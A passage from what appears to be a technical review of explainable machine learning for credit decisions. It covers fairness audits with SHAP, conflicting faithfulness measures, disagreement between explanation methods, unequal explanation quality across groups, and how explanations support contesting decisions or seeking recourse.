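If the auditor accepts district as a relevant input, people in the same district should get the same explanations. They do with interventional SHAP but not with conditional SHAP, even though the model is the same and refuses everyone in the district. If the auditor regards district as a proxy, no relevant inputs are left to hold fixed, so the auditor compares all of group A with all of group B, and the bank fails with either version of SHAP. Popoola and Sheppard acknowledge that fair explanations are not the same as a fair model. In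 this example, how the auditor classifies district matters more than anything SHAP calculates.

### Can observational data settle the matter?

Popoola and Sheppard also claim that, without assumptions about causes, observational data (records of what actually happened) can't establish whether explanations are fair. The records show each person as a member of only one group, so nobody can observe the explanation that person would have received as a member of another.

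This claim is too strong for the condition as stated. The condition compares different people who share the same relevant inputs, and an auditor can estimate that from records if enough people from each group have those inputs. Small numbers make this harder in practice. Ferrara found that standard fairness measures often raise false alarms about small groups, such as those defined by race, sex and age together. If group membership is one of the model's inputs, the auditor can also change it and rerun the model. Neither method shows how an applicant's income or address would have differed if she had always belonged to another group. Answering that does require causal assumptions.

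They give another argument that applies to any explanation method that sees only a model's inputs and outputs. The owner could build a model that behaves fairly on the auditor's test cases and unfairly on real applicants. Such a method therefore can't certify that a model is fair if its owner might be cheating this way. Auditors may still be able to learn something about an honest owner's model.

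The survey's account of earlier research also needs checking. Popoola and Sheppard write in one place that Anders and colleagues proved in a 2020 paper that no explanation method of a certain type can reliably tell fair models from unfair ones, but elsewhere that the paper contains specific attacks and no such general theorem. They also repeatedly cite a paper by Begley and colleagues as evidence that SHAP and LIME explanations are less accurate and less stable for minority patients. Its abstract describes a method for splitting unfairness among inputs and doesn't mention patients or differences in the quality of explanations.

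### What changes when sex or race changes?

Some tests estimate how a model would have treated the same person if she had been a man, or if she had been white. Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann argued in 2020 that such tests rely on a mistaken view of what sex and race are. Causal models usually treat sex as a separate trait that affects a person's work, income and family duties. According to Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, many of these supposed effects are part of what makes sex a social category. In a particular society, being a woman may partly consist in being expected to look after children. If so, nobody can change a person's sex while keeping that expectation the same. Deck and colleagues mention a related criticism from social scientists, that formal fairness measures rely on constructed categories such as race and gender.

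The objection affects tests that switch a protected attribute, but not a comparison of approval rates in groups A and B, which doesn't require imagining anyone as a member of the other group. The Austrian employment model, for example, makes one deduction for being female and another, applied only to women, for care duties. With both deductions, the 40-year-old mother in the earlier example has a 42% chance of employment. If an auditor removes only the deduction for being female, her chance rises to about 46%. If the auditor also removes the deduction for care duties, it rises to 49%, the same as for a father in her position. To choose between these figures, the auditor has to decide whether penalising a woman for looking after children is a way of penalising her for being a woman.

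## How accurately do explanations describe the model?

An explanation can reveal discrimination only if it accurately describes how the model made its decision, and most other uses of explanations also require this accuracy. If a bank tells an applicant that it refused her because of her debt, she may spend a year paying it off, and gain little if the model's decision depended mainly on her district. A developer who is given the wrong cause of an error will fix the wrong part of the model. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, write that US lawmakers made lenders explain refusals partly to discourage discrimination. The requirement can't do this if lenders can give a harmless reason in place of the real one.

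### Three measures of faithfulness

Researchers usually test faithfulness by changing a model's inputs and watching its output. Write $s(x)$ for the model's score in favour of the decision, such as the probability that it refuses applicant $x$. *Infidelity* treats a feature attribution $\phi$ as a forecast of how this score will change:

$$\text{INFD}(\phi)=\mathbb{E}_{I}\Bigl[\bigl(\phi^{\top}I-[s(x)-s(x-I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

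Here $I$ is a random change to the inputs, $s(x)-s(x-I)$ is the resulting drop in the score, and $\phi^{\top}I$ is the drop predicted from the attribution. An infidelity of zero means that the predicted and actual drops always match.

Two other measures apply to a *rationale* $R$, a set of inputs that the explanation picks out as important:

$$\text{SUFF}(R)=s(x)-s(x^{R})\qquad\text{COMP}(R)=s(x)-s(x^{\setminus R})$$

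*Sufficiency* compares the original score with the score when only the inputs in $R$ remain ($x^{R}$). A low value is good because these inputs nearly produce the decision by themselves. *Comprehensiveness* compares the original score with the score without those inputs ($x^{\setminus R}$), and a high value is good. Both measures come from research on text, where researchers can delete words. In a loan application, removing an input can mean replacing it with the value of a typical approved applicant.

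These measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Suppose a model gives a typical approved applicant a 10% probability of refusal. It adds 50 percentage points for low income, high debt or both, and 30 for living in a group B district. An applicant with all three has a 90% probability of refusal. One explanation gives her income as the reason, and another gives her district.

| Explanation | Refusal probability, keeping only this input | Refusal probability, removing this input | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
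|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 60% | 90% | 30 | 0 |
| District | 40% | 60% | 50 | 30 |

Income ranks above district on sufficiency but below it on comprehensiveness. Her low income alone moves the model further towards a refusal than her district does, but removing income changes nothing because her high debt triggers the same penalty.

Infidelity can rank the same two attributions in opposite orders, depending on how the test changes the inputs. Suppose each input is coded as 1 for the applicant's value and 0 for the typical value. One attribution gives 0 to income, 0 to debt and 30 to district. Another gives them 25, 25 and 30, which are the SHAP values if the typical applicant is the reference. If the test replaces one input at a time, the first attribution predicts every change correctly and has an infidelity of 0, while the second has an infidelity of about 417. If the test replaces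 all three at once, the applicant's score drops by 80 points. The second attribution predicts this drop correctly and has an infidelity of 0, while the first underestimates it by 50 points and has an infidelity of 2,500.

Shanklin and colleagues prove that all three measures can conflict with one another. In their example, a model with four inputs has three possible explanations, each of which scores best on a different measure.

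### What does an explanation claim?

Shanklin and colleagues trace these conflicts to three choices, which they write as

$$\text{Faith}(e;x,s)=\mathcal{A}_{\omega\sim\nu}\bigl[\ell(\omega;s)\bigr]$$

To assess an explanation $e$, the evaluator chooses which altered inputs to compare with the original ($\nu$), which model response counts in the explanation's favour ($\ell$), and how to combine the results ($\mathcal{A}$), usually by averaging. Eight published measures fit this form.

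They conclude that all the measures require an explanation to be accurate about the model's behaviour, and that this requirement is incomplete until someone specifies what the explanation claims. "Income was important" could mean that the refusal depended on income, or that low income was enough for a refusal. In the example above, the first claim is false and the second is closer to the truth. On this view, people should choose a measure based on how someone will use the explanation.

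They find agreement partly because of the measures they selected, all of which compare a model's scores on different inputs. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who want an explanation to match the network's internal computation, might reject all eight. Like interventional SHAP, tests that replace inputs can create unrealistic combinations, and the model's response to these may reveal little about its normal behaviour.

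Shanklin and colleagues use US credit notices to show how an explanation's purpose can settle some of the choices. When US lenders refuse credit, they must give their principal reasons in a notice, and official guidance requires these reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed selecting the reasons by comparing the applicant with an approved reference profile, using Shapley values to divide the difference in scores among groups of related inputs, and naming the groups with the largest shares.

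A reference close to the cut-off suits the purpose of the notices better, since an applicant wants to know where she fell short of approval. One example in the official guidance compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a reference, although the researchers' illustration uses a much stronger profile.

Even among references near the cut-off, the choice of reference can change the explanation. On the bank's published scorecard, either lower debts or a higher income would have taken the refused applicant just past the cut-off. If she is compared with someone who differs from her in only one of these, the explanation attributes the refusal entirely to that factor. The official example avoids an arbitrary choice between the two comparisons by using averages for everyone near the cut-off.

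The purpose of the notices doesn't determine how to treat inputs that affect the score jointly. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to a risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 each to credit history and credit use, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and enquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either named input. If the lender had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

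Ranking inputs by the effect of correcting each one alone would fix this problem, but it would miss both faults when either one is enough for a penalty, as with income and debt above. Correcting only one leaves the penalty unchanged, so the notice would mention neither. Shanklin and colleagues leave the question open.

### When explanation methods disagree

A lender also has to choose an explanation method, and the common ones often explain the same decision differently. Krishna, Han and colleagues, in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), interviewed data scientists, 84% of whom said they encountered such disagreements in their daily work. The researchers also compared six methods on four benchmarks. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, they found median rank correlations below 0.5 between methods that people widely treat as interchangeable. A rank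 correlation of 1 means that two methods put the inputs in the same order, and 0 means that their orders are unrelated.

Some of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. For the applicant with low income and high debt, a method that removes one input at a time gives income a score of 0, while SHAP gives it 25, and both are correct. *GRANITE* (2026) attributes disagreement between comparable methods to how they fill in missing inputs and how they treat interactions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* therefore recommends checking that two methods share these settings before concluding that either is unreliable. An applicant who gets a letter with one explanation can't check this, because she sees neither the settings nor the other methods' results.

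More recent work has looked at what happens when most of the set-up stays the same:

- **Different methods, same model:** *XALIGN* (2026) compared LIME with two ways of computing SHAP values, in case studies that included German credit data. The three did not always agree on the size of an input's effect, or on whether it counted for or against a given outcome.
- **Different coding of an input, same model:** *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tested the effect of grouping people's exact ages into bands. This changed the predicted class of at most 5.8% of people, but up to 94% had a large change in their SHAP values while their predicted class stayed the same.
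- **Different models, same method:** *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) found that models can make matching predictions and still get different SHAP values.

In the experiment with ages, grouping mostly changed the size of the SHAP values and not which input mattered most. A letter that gave those values would therefore have changed, even though the main reason would often have stayed the same. Running LIME again changed its ranking of inputs more than grouping the ages did, so a bank that ran it twice might give the same applicant two different lists of reasons.

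### Less accurate explanations for some groups

An explanation method that is accurate on average can be less accurate for some groups. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, tested this with data on incomes, bar exam results, reoffending and deaths in intensive care. They trained neural networks and logistic regressions, then explained them with LIME, SHAP and two kinds of simpler model that imitate the original on the whole dataset. One of their main measures was *fidelity*, the share of cases in which the explanation's simple model made the same prediction as the original model.

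When LIME explained the neural network that predicted incomes, its fidelity differed by 20.6 percentage points between women and men. On the bar exam data, fidelity for the worst-served racial group was 21.4 points below the average. The gaps between groups were at most 2.4 points on the other two datasets, and also at most 2.4 points for logistic regressions on any dataset.

Popoola and Sheppard warn of "double jeopardy", in which the groups most exposed to biased predictions also get the least reliable explanations. This can happen, but Balagopalan and colleagues found that the group with the worst explanations was not always the minority.

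SHAP showed no gaps between groups when it used every input, but this is weak evidence that it treats groups equally, because SHAP values always add up to the prediction, even if they don't divide it sensibly among the inputs. Gaps appeared when the explanations used fewer inputs, as explanations for the public usually do.

Unequal errors can also hide discrimination. Let $B(x)$ be the model's decision, 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, and let $E(x)$ be the explanation's imitation of it. Write $\text{DP}$ for the difference in approval rates between groups 1 and 0. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that

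$$\text{DP}(E)-\text{DP}(B)=\mathbb{E}[E(x)-B(x)\mid g=1]-\mathbb{E}[E(x)-B(x)\mid g=0]$$

where $g$ is the person's group. Suppose a bank's model approves 70% of group 1 and 50% of group 0, while a simplified version of it approves 65% and 60%. The average error is −5 points for group 1 and +10 for group 0. The simplified version therefore shows a gap of 5 points where the real one is 20.

This formula uses only average errors, so mistaken approvals and mistaken refusals can cancel out. They largely did in the incomes data, where fidelity differed by 20.6 points between women and men but the average error differed by only 0.8 points. Someone using these explanations to compare approval rates would have been nearly right, but one sex would have received far more wrong explanations.

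Retraining LIME to focus on the cases it got wrong reduced but did not eliminate the gaps for neural networks on three of the four datasets. Giving each group equal weight when training a decision tree to imitate the model mostly did not help.

Similar gaps occur in explanations of text classifiers. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues, 2025) applied six explanation methods to five fairly small language models. It compared the explanations for texts about women and men on faithfulness, stability under small changes to the text, and simplicity. Across 5,040 combinations of dataset, model, method, measure and random seed, 72.4% showed a statistically significant difference, and 54.8% showed one of at least modest size. The differences persisted in models trained only on pairs of sentences identical apart from words such as "he" and "she", but those models' task was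 to identify gender, which made such words unusually important. Differences were less common when the models predicted reoffending.

*Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation—Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert, 2026) tested whether explanations of hate speech classifiers highlighted the same words that human annotators had marked as their reasons. For one standard model, agreement on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.58 for posts about women and 0.47 for posts about refugees. The paper reports the largest gap as 0.08, although these two scores differ by 0.11. A new training method, which taught the model to use the annotators' words and hide information about the target group, reduced the gap to 0.03.

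*Plausibility* is how well an explanation matches human judgment. Talukdar and colleagues caution against confusing it with faithfulness, which is how accurately the explanation describes the model. If a model flags a post because it contains the word "refugee", an explanation that highlights an insult in the same post is plausible but unfaithful.

More capable language models may show fewer differences between social groups in how faithfully they write up explanations. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) found 19 such differences, none of them in the two most expensive models tested.

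### How much can a correct explanation tell someone?

Even a perfectly faithful explanation can be useless. If a bank tells an applicant "the model refused you because it predicted that you should be refused", the explanation is true but gives the applicant no new information. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) examines when an explanation tells people anything about a model's other decisions.

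Suppose the applicant $x_0$ knows only that the bank's model $f$ belongs to some class of functions $\mathcal{F}$, such as decision trees with at most five levels. After the decision, she can rule out every function that would have given her a different result. An explanation $\mathcal{E}$ may let her rule out more:

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}=\{g\in\mathcal{F}: g(x_0)=f(x_0)\}$$

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}=\{g\in\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}: \mathcal{E}(g,x_0)=\mathcal{E}(f,x_0)\}$$

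Now draw a random sample $S$ of $n$ other people, and write $\mathcal{F}|_S$ for all the lists of predictions that functions in $\mathcal{F}$ could give them. The explanation is *informative* for samples of that size if

$$\Pr_{S}\bigl(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}|_S\subsetneq\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}|_S\bigr)>0$$

In words, there must be some chance that the explanation rules out a list of predictions that was possible before. This is a low bar, but common methods fail it when the model could be arbitrarily complicated:

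| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, the rate at which the score changes with each input | Smooth functions in general, even if their slopes have a known limit | Smooth functions whose slopes are limited and cannot change abruptly |
| SHAP (interventional) | Trees of any depth | Trees with a known maximum depth |
| Anchor | Trees of any depth, if the rule has exceptions | Trees with a known maximum depth, or any tree if the rule has no exceptions |
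| Counterfactual | Trees of any depth and continuous functions, if a closer counterfactual may exist | Trees with a known maximum depth, or all these functions if no closer counterfactual exists |

These theorems assume exact explanations and inputs that vary continuously. The proofs of the negative ones share the idea that a rich enough class contains a function that gives the required explanation for $x_0$ and any chosen predictions for the people in the sample. For SHAP, the applicant's values depend only on the average prediction and on predictions for people who share at least one exact value with her, such as an income of €28,000.00, and with continuous inputs a random sample contains no such people. Collecting any finite number of explanations doesn't help either, provided that, for anchors, the rules don't overlap.

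The bank might correctly tell the applicant that it would have approved her with debts of €5,000. If she knows nothing else about the model, she can't be sure that it would approve her with €4,900. If the bank also guaranteed that a higher income or a lower debt never reduces anyone's score, she could infer from the same counterfactual that the model approves everyone in her district who earns at least as much as she does and owes €5,000 or less.

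A model's simplicity helps people only if they know about it. If a bank uses a shallow decision tree but keeps this secret, applicants are no better informed than if the tree were deep. Günther and colleagues therefore recommend adding information about the model's complexity or stability to its explanations.

The negative results concern what people can conclude with certainty. An applicant might reasonably guess that a bank's model rarely switches from approval to refusal when debt falls by €100, and the theorems don't establish how often she would be wrong. They also assume continuous inputs, which fits some loan data badly because many applicants share a district or an income band. Günther and colleagues show that SHAP can be informative about functions that stay constant within fixed bands, as the bank's scorecard does. They also accept that uninformative explanations can be useful for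 finding programming errors, where an occasional wrong guess does little harm.

### Can outsiders check the explanations?

People who don't trust a bank might pool the decisions and explanations they received and look for contradictions. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) shows that this can require an impossible amount of data. The paper treats an explanation of the decision about person $x$ as a region $R_x$ of similar people and a simple rule $g_x$ that should match the model $f$ there. Anchors fit this description directly, and LIME and gradients fit it approximately. SHAP doesn't fit, so the results don't cover it.

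The error of one explanation is the share of people in its region for whom the rule is wrong:

$$L(x)=\Pr_{x'}\bigl[g_x(x')\neq f(x')\mid x'\in R_x\bigr]$$

The auditor chooses a limit $\gamma$, such as 10%, and wants to estimate how often explanations reach or exceed it, $L_\gamma=\Pr_x[L(x)\ge\gamma]$. The auditor sees only $n$ random people and the decisions and explanations they received.

The difficulty depends on the *locality* $\lambda$, the smallest share of the population that any explanation's region covers. For any auditing method there are a model and a set of explanations for which the estimate will be wrong at least a third of the time if

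$$n\le\frac{c_0}{\varepsilon\,\lambda^{1-c_1\varepsilon}}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the larger of two small margins of error the auditor allows, and $c_0$ and $c_1$ are constants. The proof assumes that $\lambda$ is small and that, roughly speaking, at least one input varies continuously. The number of cases needed therefore grows almost in proportion to $1/\lambda$. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also give a method that succeeds with a number of cases proportional to $1/\lambda$, up to logarithmic factors, so small regions are the main obstacle.

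An anchor that covers 8% of applicants can be tested on about 800 people in a dataset of 10,000, but if a LIME explanation holds for only one applicant in a million, the same dataset will probably contain nobody to test it on except the person who received it.

The region an explanation covers can become very small when a model has many inputs. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct a dataset with $d$ inputs in which the two classes lie on nested spheres. For people on the outer sphere, any explanation that uses a linear rule within a ball-shaped region is either wrong for at least a sixth of the region or covers at most $3^{1-d}$ of the population. That limit is one person in nine with three inputs and about one in 1.2 billion with 20 inputs.

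Real loan data may be easier to explain than these spheres. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg think that auditors can check anchors when a table has few inputs. But passing their test would not by itself make an explanation trustworthy, because a rule can match the model and still mislead people in other ways.

A company that controls both the model and its explanations can arrange the explanations to make an unfair model look fair. Auditors therefore need access to the model itself. An auditor could then invent 1,000 realistic applicants similar to one refused person, run them through the model and count how often the explanation's rule fails to match the model's decisions, even if almost no real applicants are similar to that person. The auditor would also need evidence that the bank uses the same model for its customers, which the cryptographic commitments described earlier could help provide.

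## Does an explanation help a person contest or change a decision?

An accurate explanation can still leave an applicant unable to do anything about a bank's refusal. The information she needs to get a better decision next time differs from the information she needs to show that the bank made a mistake.

### Recourse and contestability

Huang and Grote distinguish three purposes that explanations can serve. Justification concerns whether a bank should use a model at all, and experts have to settle this for everyone the model will affect. Recourse and contestability concern a decision about one person. Someone who seeks recourse accepts the bank's refusal as sound and trusts its advice, while someone who contests the refusal has to find the bank's mistake herself, although the bank may not want her to.

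In Huang and Grote's typical counterfactual explanation, a lender would have approved a loan if the applicant's income had been $5,000 higher. On the bank's scorecard, the refused applicant would need €7,000 more. This gives her a target, but the statement is true whether or not she would have repaid the loan, so she can't learn from it whether the refusal was a mistake. It would also be true if the bank had recorded her debt wrongly. If she owes €2,000 but the bank recorded €12,000, her correct score is 72, and the bank has advised her to earn more when she only needed to get its records corrected.

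How much she must prove depends on whether she wants the bank to review its decision or reverse it. Huang and Grote distinguish these two standards of evidence and use the lower one, enough to make the bank review a decision, in their definition of contestability.

### The original hopes

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, hoped that counterfactuals would help people understand decisions, contest them and get better ones. For example, a lender refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 and explains that it would have approved an income of £45,000. If the lender holds tens of thousands of items of data about the applicant, checking them all for errors is impractical, but with the explanation the applicant knows to check the income figure. The explanation also reveals little about the lender's model. Wachter and colleagues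 accepted that counterfactuals don't provide the statistical evidence needed to assess a model for racial bias.

In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Selbst and Barocas (2018) replied that the only ground for contesting a decision in Wachter and colleagues' examples was inaccurate or missing data. They thought counterfactuals were mainly useful for planning, and that relying on them shifts responsibility for bad outcomes from a system's designers to the people it affects.

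Selbst and Barocas also described the hope that people could compare an explanation with their own intuitions. Researchers once found that a model had linked asthma to a lower risk of death from pneumonia. Anyone who knew about asthma could see that something was wrong. Patients with asthma did better in the data because they went to hospital sooner and got more intensive treatment. But if the model had relied on skin cancer, even a doctor might not have known whether this was an error. Selbst and Barocas warned that intuition helps least with unexpected patterns, which are what make machine learning most valuable.

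### What counts as a wrong decision

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, examine how much explanations combined with intuitions can prove. They start with three definitions:

$$d^*(i)=y^{(i)}\qquad d(x)=\mathbf{1}[p(x)>\tau]\qquad \hat d(\tilde x)=\mathbf{1}[\hat p(\tilde x)>\tau]$$

The *normatively correct* decision $d^*$ is to approve person $i$ if they would repay ($y^{(i)}=1$). The *epistemically correct* decision $d$ is to approve them if the true chance of repayment $p(x)$, among people with the same characteristics $x$, exceeds the cut-off $\tau$. The bank's actual decision $\hat d$ uses the model's estimate $\hat p$ and the recorded characteristics $\tilde x$, either of which may be wrong.

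Suppose 66 of every 100 people with the applicant's true income, debt and district would repay. Refusing her is epistemically correct, because 66 is below the bank's cut-off of 70. The model's estimate of 60 is inaccurate, but it leads to the same decision. If she is one of the 66 who would repay, the refusal is still normatively wrong.

These definitions hold the bank to its own standards. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave aside ethical objections, such as the view that a bank shouldn't judge people by where they live. A refusal could therefore be correct in both senses and still discriminate.

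They then describe four levels of contestability, from the strongest grounds for reversal to the weakest:

| Level | What is wrong | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Normative | The bank refused someone who would repay, or approved someone who wouldn't | Relevant facts that the model left out |
| Epistemic | The decision doesn't fit the person's true characteristics | Wrong data, or disagreement among equally good models |
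| "Somewhere" contestability | The model decides wrongly about this person or someone similar | A counterfactual or anchor that conflicts with a sound intuition |
| "Somewhere" inaccuracy | The model's estimate is wrong for this person or someone similar | A LIME explanation that conflicts with a sound intuition |

### Why a conflict with intuition proves so little

Most people expect nearly identical applicants to get the same decision. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree on German credit data that refused an applicant's request to borrow 1,344 but would have approved a request for 1,382. If both requests deserve the same decision, the tree must be wrong about one of them, but the applicant can't tell from this comparison whether the mistake was the refusal or the approval.

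In one of their counterexamples, a lender scores applicants' savings from 0 to 1, and the true chance of repayment equals the score. The cut-off is 50%. The lender's faulty model estimates the chance as twice the score for scores below 0.5, and as 2 minus twice the score otherwise.

| Savings score | True chance | Model's estimate | Correct decision | Model's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 20% | 40% | Refuse | Refuse |
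| 0.26 | 26% | 52% | Refuse | Approve |
| 0.60 | 60% | 80% | Approve | Approve |
| 0.65 | 65% | 70% | Approve | Approve |

An applicant with a score of 0.20 learns that the model would have approved 0.26. Her intuition that such similar people should get the same decision is sound, since the lender should refuse both. She has found a real error, but it is in the other person's favour. (Freiesleben and colleagues use 0.25 for the second person, but the model's estimate there only equals the cut-off.)

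The last two rows illustrate a conflict between LIME's explanation and people's expectations. People expect more savings to improve an applicant's chances, but near 0.60 LIME would correctly report that more savings lower the model's estimate. The estimates are wrong, but every decision near 0.60 is right. Also, such a conflict proves an error only if LIME's linear formula fits the model closely enough. Freiesleben and colleagues give the precise condition.

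An anchor can conflict with the intuition that some facts are a sufficient reason for approval. Suppose an anchor shows that the bank refuses almost everyone with a low income and high debt, while an applicant rightly believes that anyone with large savings should get a loan. Some people have a low income, high debt and large savings, so the bank is refusing people it should approve. This doesn't help the applicant if she has no savings. If she has large savings, her refusal was wrong, but she could have worked that out from the refusal alone.

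### When equally good models disagree

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that three other kinds of evidence can justify reversing the decision. One is predictive multiplicity, which here means that the bank could just as well have built other models that disagree about the applicant, for example by using different random numbers in training.

Let $\theta$ be the smaller of two shares, the share of these models that approve her and the share that refuse her. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that a model drawn at random is epistemically wrong about her with probability at least $\theta$:

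$$P\bigl(\hat d(x)\neq d(x)\bigr)\;\ge\;\theta=\min\bigl\{P(\hat d(x)=1),\,P(\hat d(x)=0)\bigr\}$$

Suppose the bank trains 100 such models, of which 35 approve her and 65 refuse. At least 35 models are wrong whichever decision is correct, so the estimated chance that a randomly drawn model errs on her is at least 35%.

This is not the chance that her refusal was a mistake, because the bank's model is one of the 65 that refused her, and if refusal is correct, it made no error. The bound can also be low when her case looks strong. If 90 models approved her and the bank used one of the ten that refused, the bound would be 10%, because the theorem doesn't assume that the majority is more likely to be right. If all 100 refused, the bound would be zero, although they could all have learned the same mistake from the same data.

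The theorem also assumes that the bank has recorded her characteristics correctly and that its model is a random draw from the pool. A bank that tried several models and kept the most profitable did not draw at random, and Freiesleben and colleagues accept that the argument fails if the bank has good reason to think its model superior. The theorem holds the training data fixed, but *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) points out that decisions can also vary with that data, so the bound may miss some of the arbitrariness. Finally, a bank could make disagreement look small by admitting only near-copies of its own model to the pool, so Freiesleben and colleagues want the pool sampled at random and built without regard to the applicant's details.

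In Huang and Grote's terms, a figure of 35% is a good reason for the bank to review the case, but a weak one for reversing the decision. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) propose that developers retrain their model several times, measure how much the versions disagree about each person, and give this information to the organisation that uses the system. Its staff could then review cases such as this applicant's more closely. It is less clear whether staff would decide differently. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) notes that earlier research generally didn't test whether disagreement among models affects people's final decisions.

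### Wrong data and overlooked evidence

An applicant has a much stronger case if she can prove that the bank used wrong data and that the same model would approve her with the right data. Her credit history may contain duplicate entries, or the bank may have added a court record to her file from someone with the same name. This argument assumes that the model is correct, which the bank can hardly deny while it still uses the model. To make the argument, she needs to see her file and find out what result the model gives with the corrected data.

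She may also have relevant evidence that the model didn't use. Suppose 60% of people with her income, debt and district repay, but 80% do among those who have also paid their rent on time for ten years. With the rent record, she is above the cut-off of 70%. Refusing her was epistemically correct given the three original inputs, but not once the bank knows about the rent. But the bank has no model that includes rent, so nobody has calculated the 80%, and she has to persuade a member of staff that the record matters enough. Applicants will also tend to submit only the evidence that favours them.

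Freiesleben and colleagues offer a theorem in support of considering such evidence. They argue that if a lender has the best possible estimates with and without the evidence, using it never increases the expected number of normatively wrong decisions. As stated, this holds in general only for a cut-off of 50%. If 100 applicants each have a 72% chance of repayment, a bank with a cut-off of 70% approves them all, and 28 of those decisions are wrong. If rent records then divide the applicants into 50 with an 80% chance and 50 with a 64% chance, the bank approves only the first group. Ten of the people it approves default and 32 of those it refuses would have repaid, which makes 42 wrong decisions.

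The extra evidence still raises the bank's profit, from €10,000 to €25,000, if the bank earns €1,500 on each repaid loan and loses €3,500 on each default, as in the earlier example. The theorem should therefore weigh errors by their cost to the lender. On that measure the rent records improve the decisions, though they leave 32 people who would have repaid worse off.

### What counterfactuals miss

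Freiesleben and colleagues set discrimination aside, but Huang and Grote consider it one of the main grounds for contesting a decision. A counterfactual can be strong evidence of discrimination. If an employer's model rejected a candidate but would have given him an interview had he been white, he has a basis for demanding a review. But one explanation is unlikely to serve for both recourse and revealing discrimination. The explanations people usually get are meant for recourse, so they concern things a person can change, while discrimination usually involves things a person can't, such as race or sex.

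Checking for discrimination may take many counterfactuals. A model might reject a non-white woman who would also have been rejected as a white woman or a non-white man, but accepted as a white man. If each protected attribute has one alternative value, three attributes give seven combinations to check and ten give 1,023. Even the right counterfactual may not be enough. Kyle Behm, the rejected job applicant with bipolar disorder, would also have needed to connect his test result to his condition and show that the condition didn't affect his work.

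A model can also be accurate in general but wrong about an unusual person. In one of Huang and Grote's examples, a hospital's model predicts that a vegan patient has a high risk of chronic fatigue, but would not predict this if he ate meat. The link between diet and fatigue makes sense for most people, because vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But this patient has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron. Knowing this counterfactual could help him challenge the prediction, but only if he knew enough medicine to see why it matters.

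Clerical errors, outdated records and wrong formulas are even harder to find this way. Suppose a bank refuses a mortgage because it has miscalculated the applicant's ratio of debt to income. A counterfactual about the ratio would expose the error, but she might instead get one about her savings, which wouldn't. Huang and Grote conclude that it is easier to show people their records and ask whether the records are correct. A bank that chooses the counterfactuals can also avoid embarrassing ones, which Sullivan and Kasirzadeh call "explanation hacking".

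Huang and Grote therefore propose letting people query the model a limited number of times with inputs they choose. A rejected candidate could test whether a different race, a better test score or both would have changed the result. A single query may be enough to reveal a data error. If the refused applicant enters her true income, debt and district and the model's output is an approval, the bank must have used different data. This check works only if the bank has kept a copy of the model it used to refuse her.

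Queries have to be limited because someone who asked enough of them could reconstruct the model or infer private information about other people. Many applicants also wouldn't know what to ask, so Huang and Grote suggest that caseworkers help them, at considerable cost. Their proposal is an untested sketch. Freiesleben and colleagues independently recommend similar access to the model, and argue that European data protection law may already entitle people to it.

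### The limits of recourse

An applicant who accepts the refusal may still be told something she can't act on, such as that the bank would have approved her if she were three years younger. Other advice may seem practical but not help. If a model gives points for both a higher income and a long time in the same job, she might change jobs to earn more and lose as many points as she gains. Most methods for finding counterfactuals ignore such connections. Researchers have looked for the easiest action that would lead to approval once its side effects are taken into account, but this requires knowing how changing one of a person's circumstances affects the others.

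Sound advice can also become outdated. Suppose the applicant spends a year reducing her debt to €5,500, but by then the bank has a new scorecard that gives full points only for debt below €5,000. Wachter and colleagues recognised that counterfactuals are reliable only if the model stays much the same. They suggested that a lender could keep using the old model for an applicant, or promise to approve them if they met the stated terms within a fixed period. Such a promise could be expensive if the bank replaced the model because people who met those terms kept defaulting.

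Some groups may have to do more than others to get approved. Cavus and Yardimci (2026), in *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?*, compared the changes that counterfactuals required of different groups in five datasets. In credit data from Taiwan, refused women had to change 0.78 more inputs on average than refused men when the model was a logistic regression, and 0.15 more when it was a boosted tree model. These figures are a rough guide to effort, since one input may be much harder to change than another. They also sampled at most 50 refused people per group, and counted any gap that favoured women as zero.

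Across the five datasets, the type of model made no statistically significant difference to these gaps, but the method of finding counterfactuals did. Gaps were larger with a method that used the most similar approved applicant in the data as the target, perhaps because some groups had few approved members to match. They almost disappeared with a method that searched more freely for small changes. A bank might therefore reduce the gaps by changing its advice without changing its model. Making the model's decisions fairer was a less reliable way to reduce them. Reweighting the training data, for example, tended to increase the gaps in recourse.

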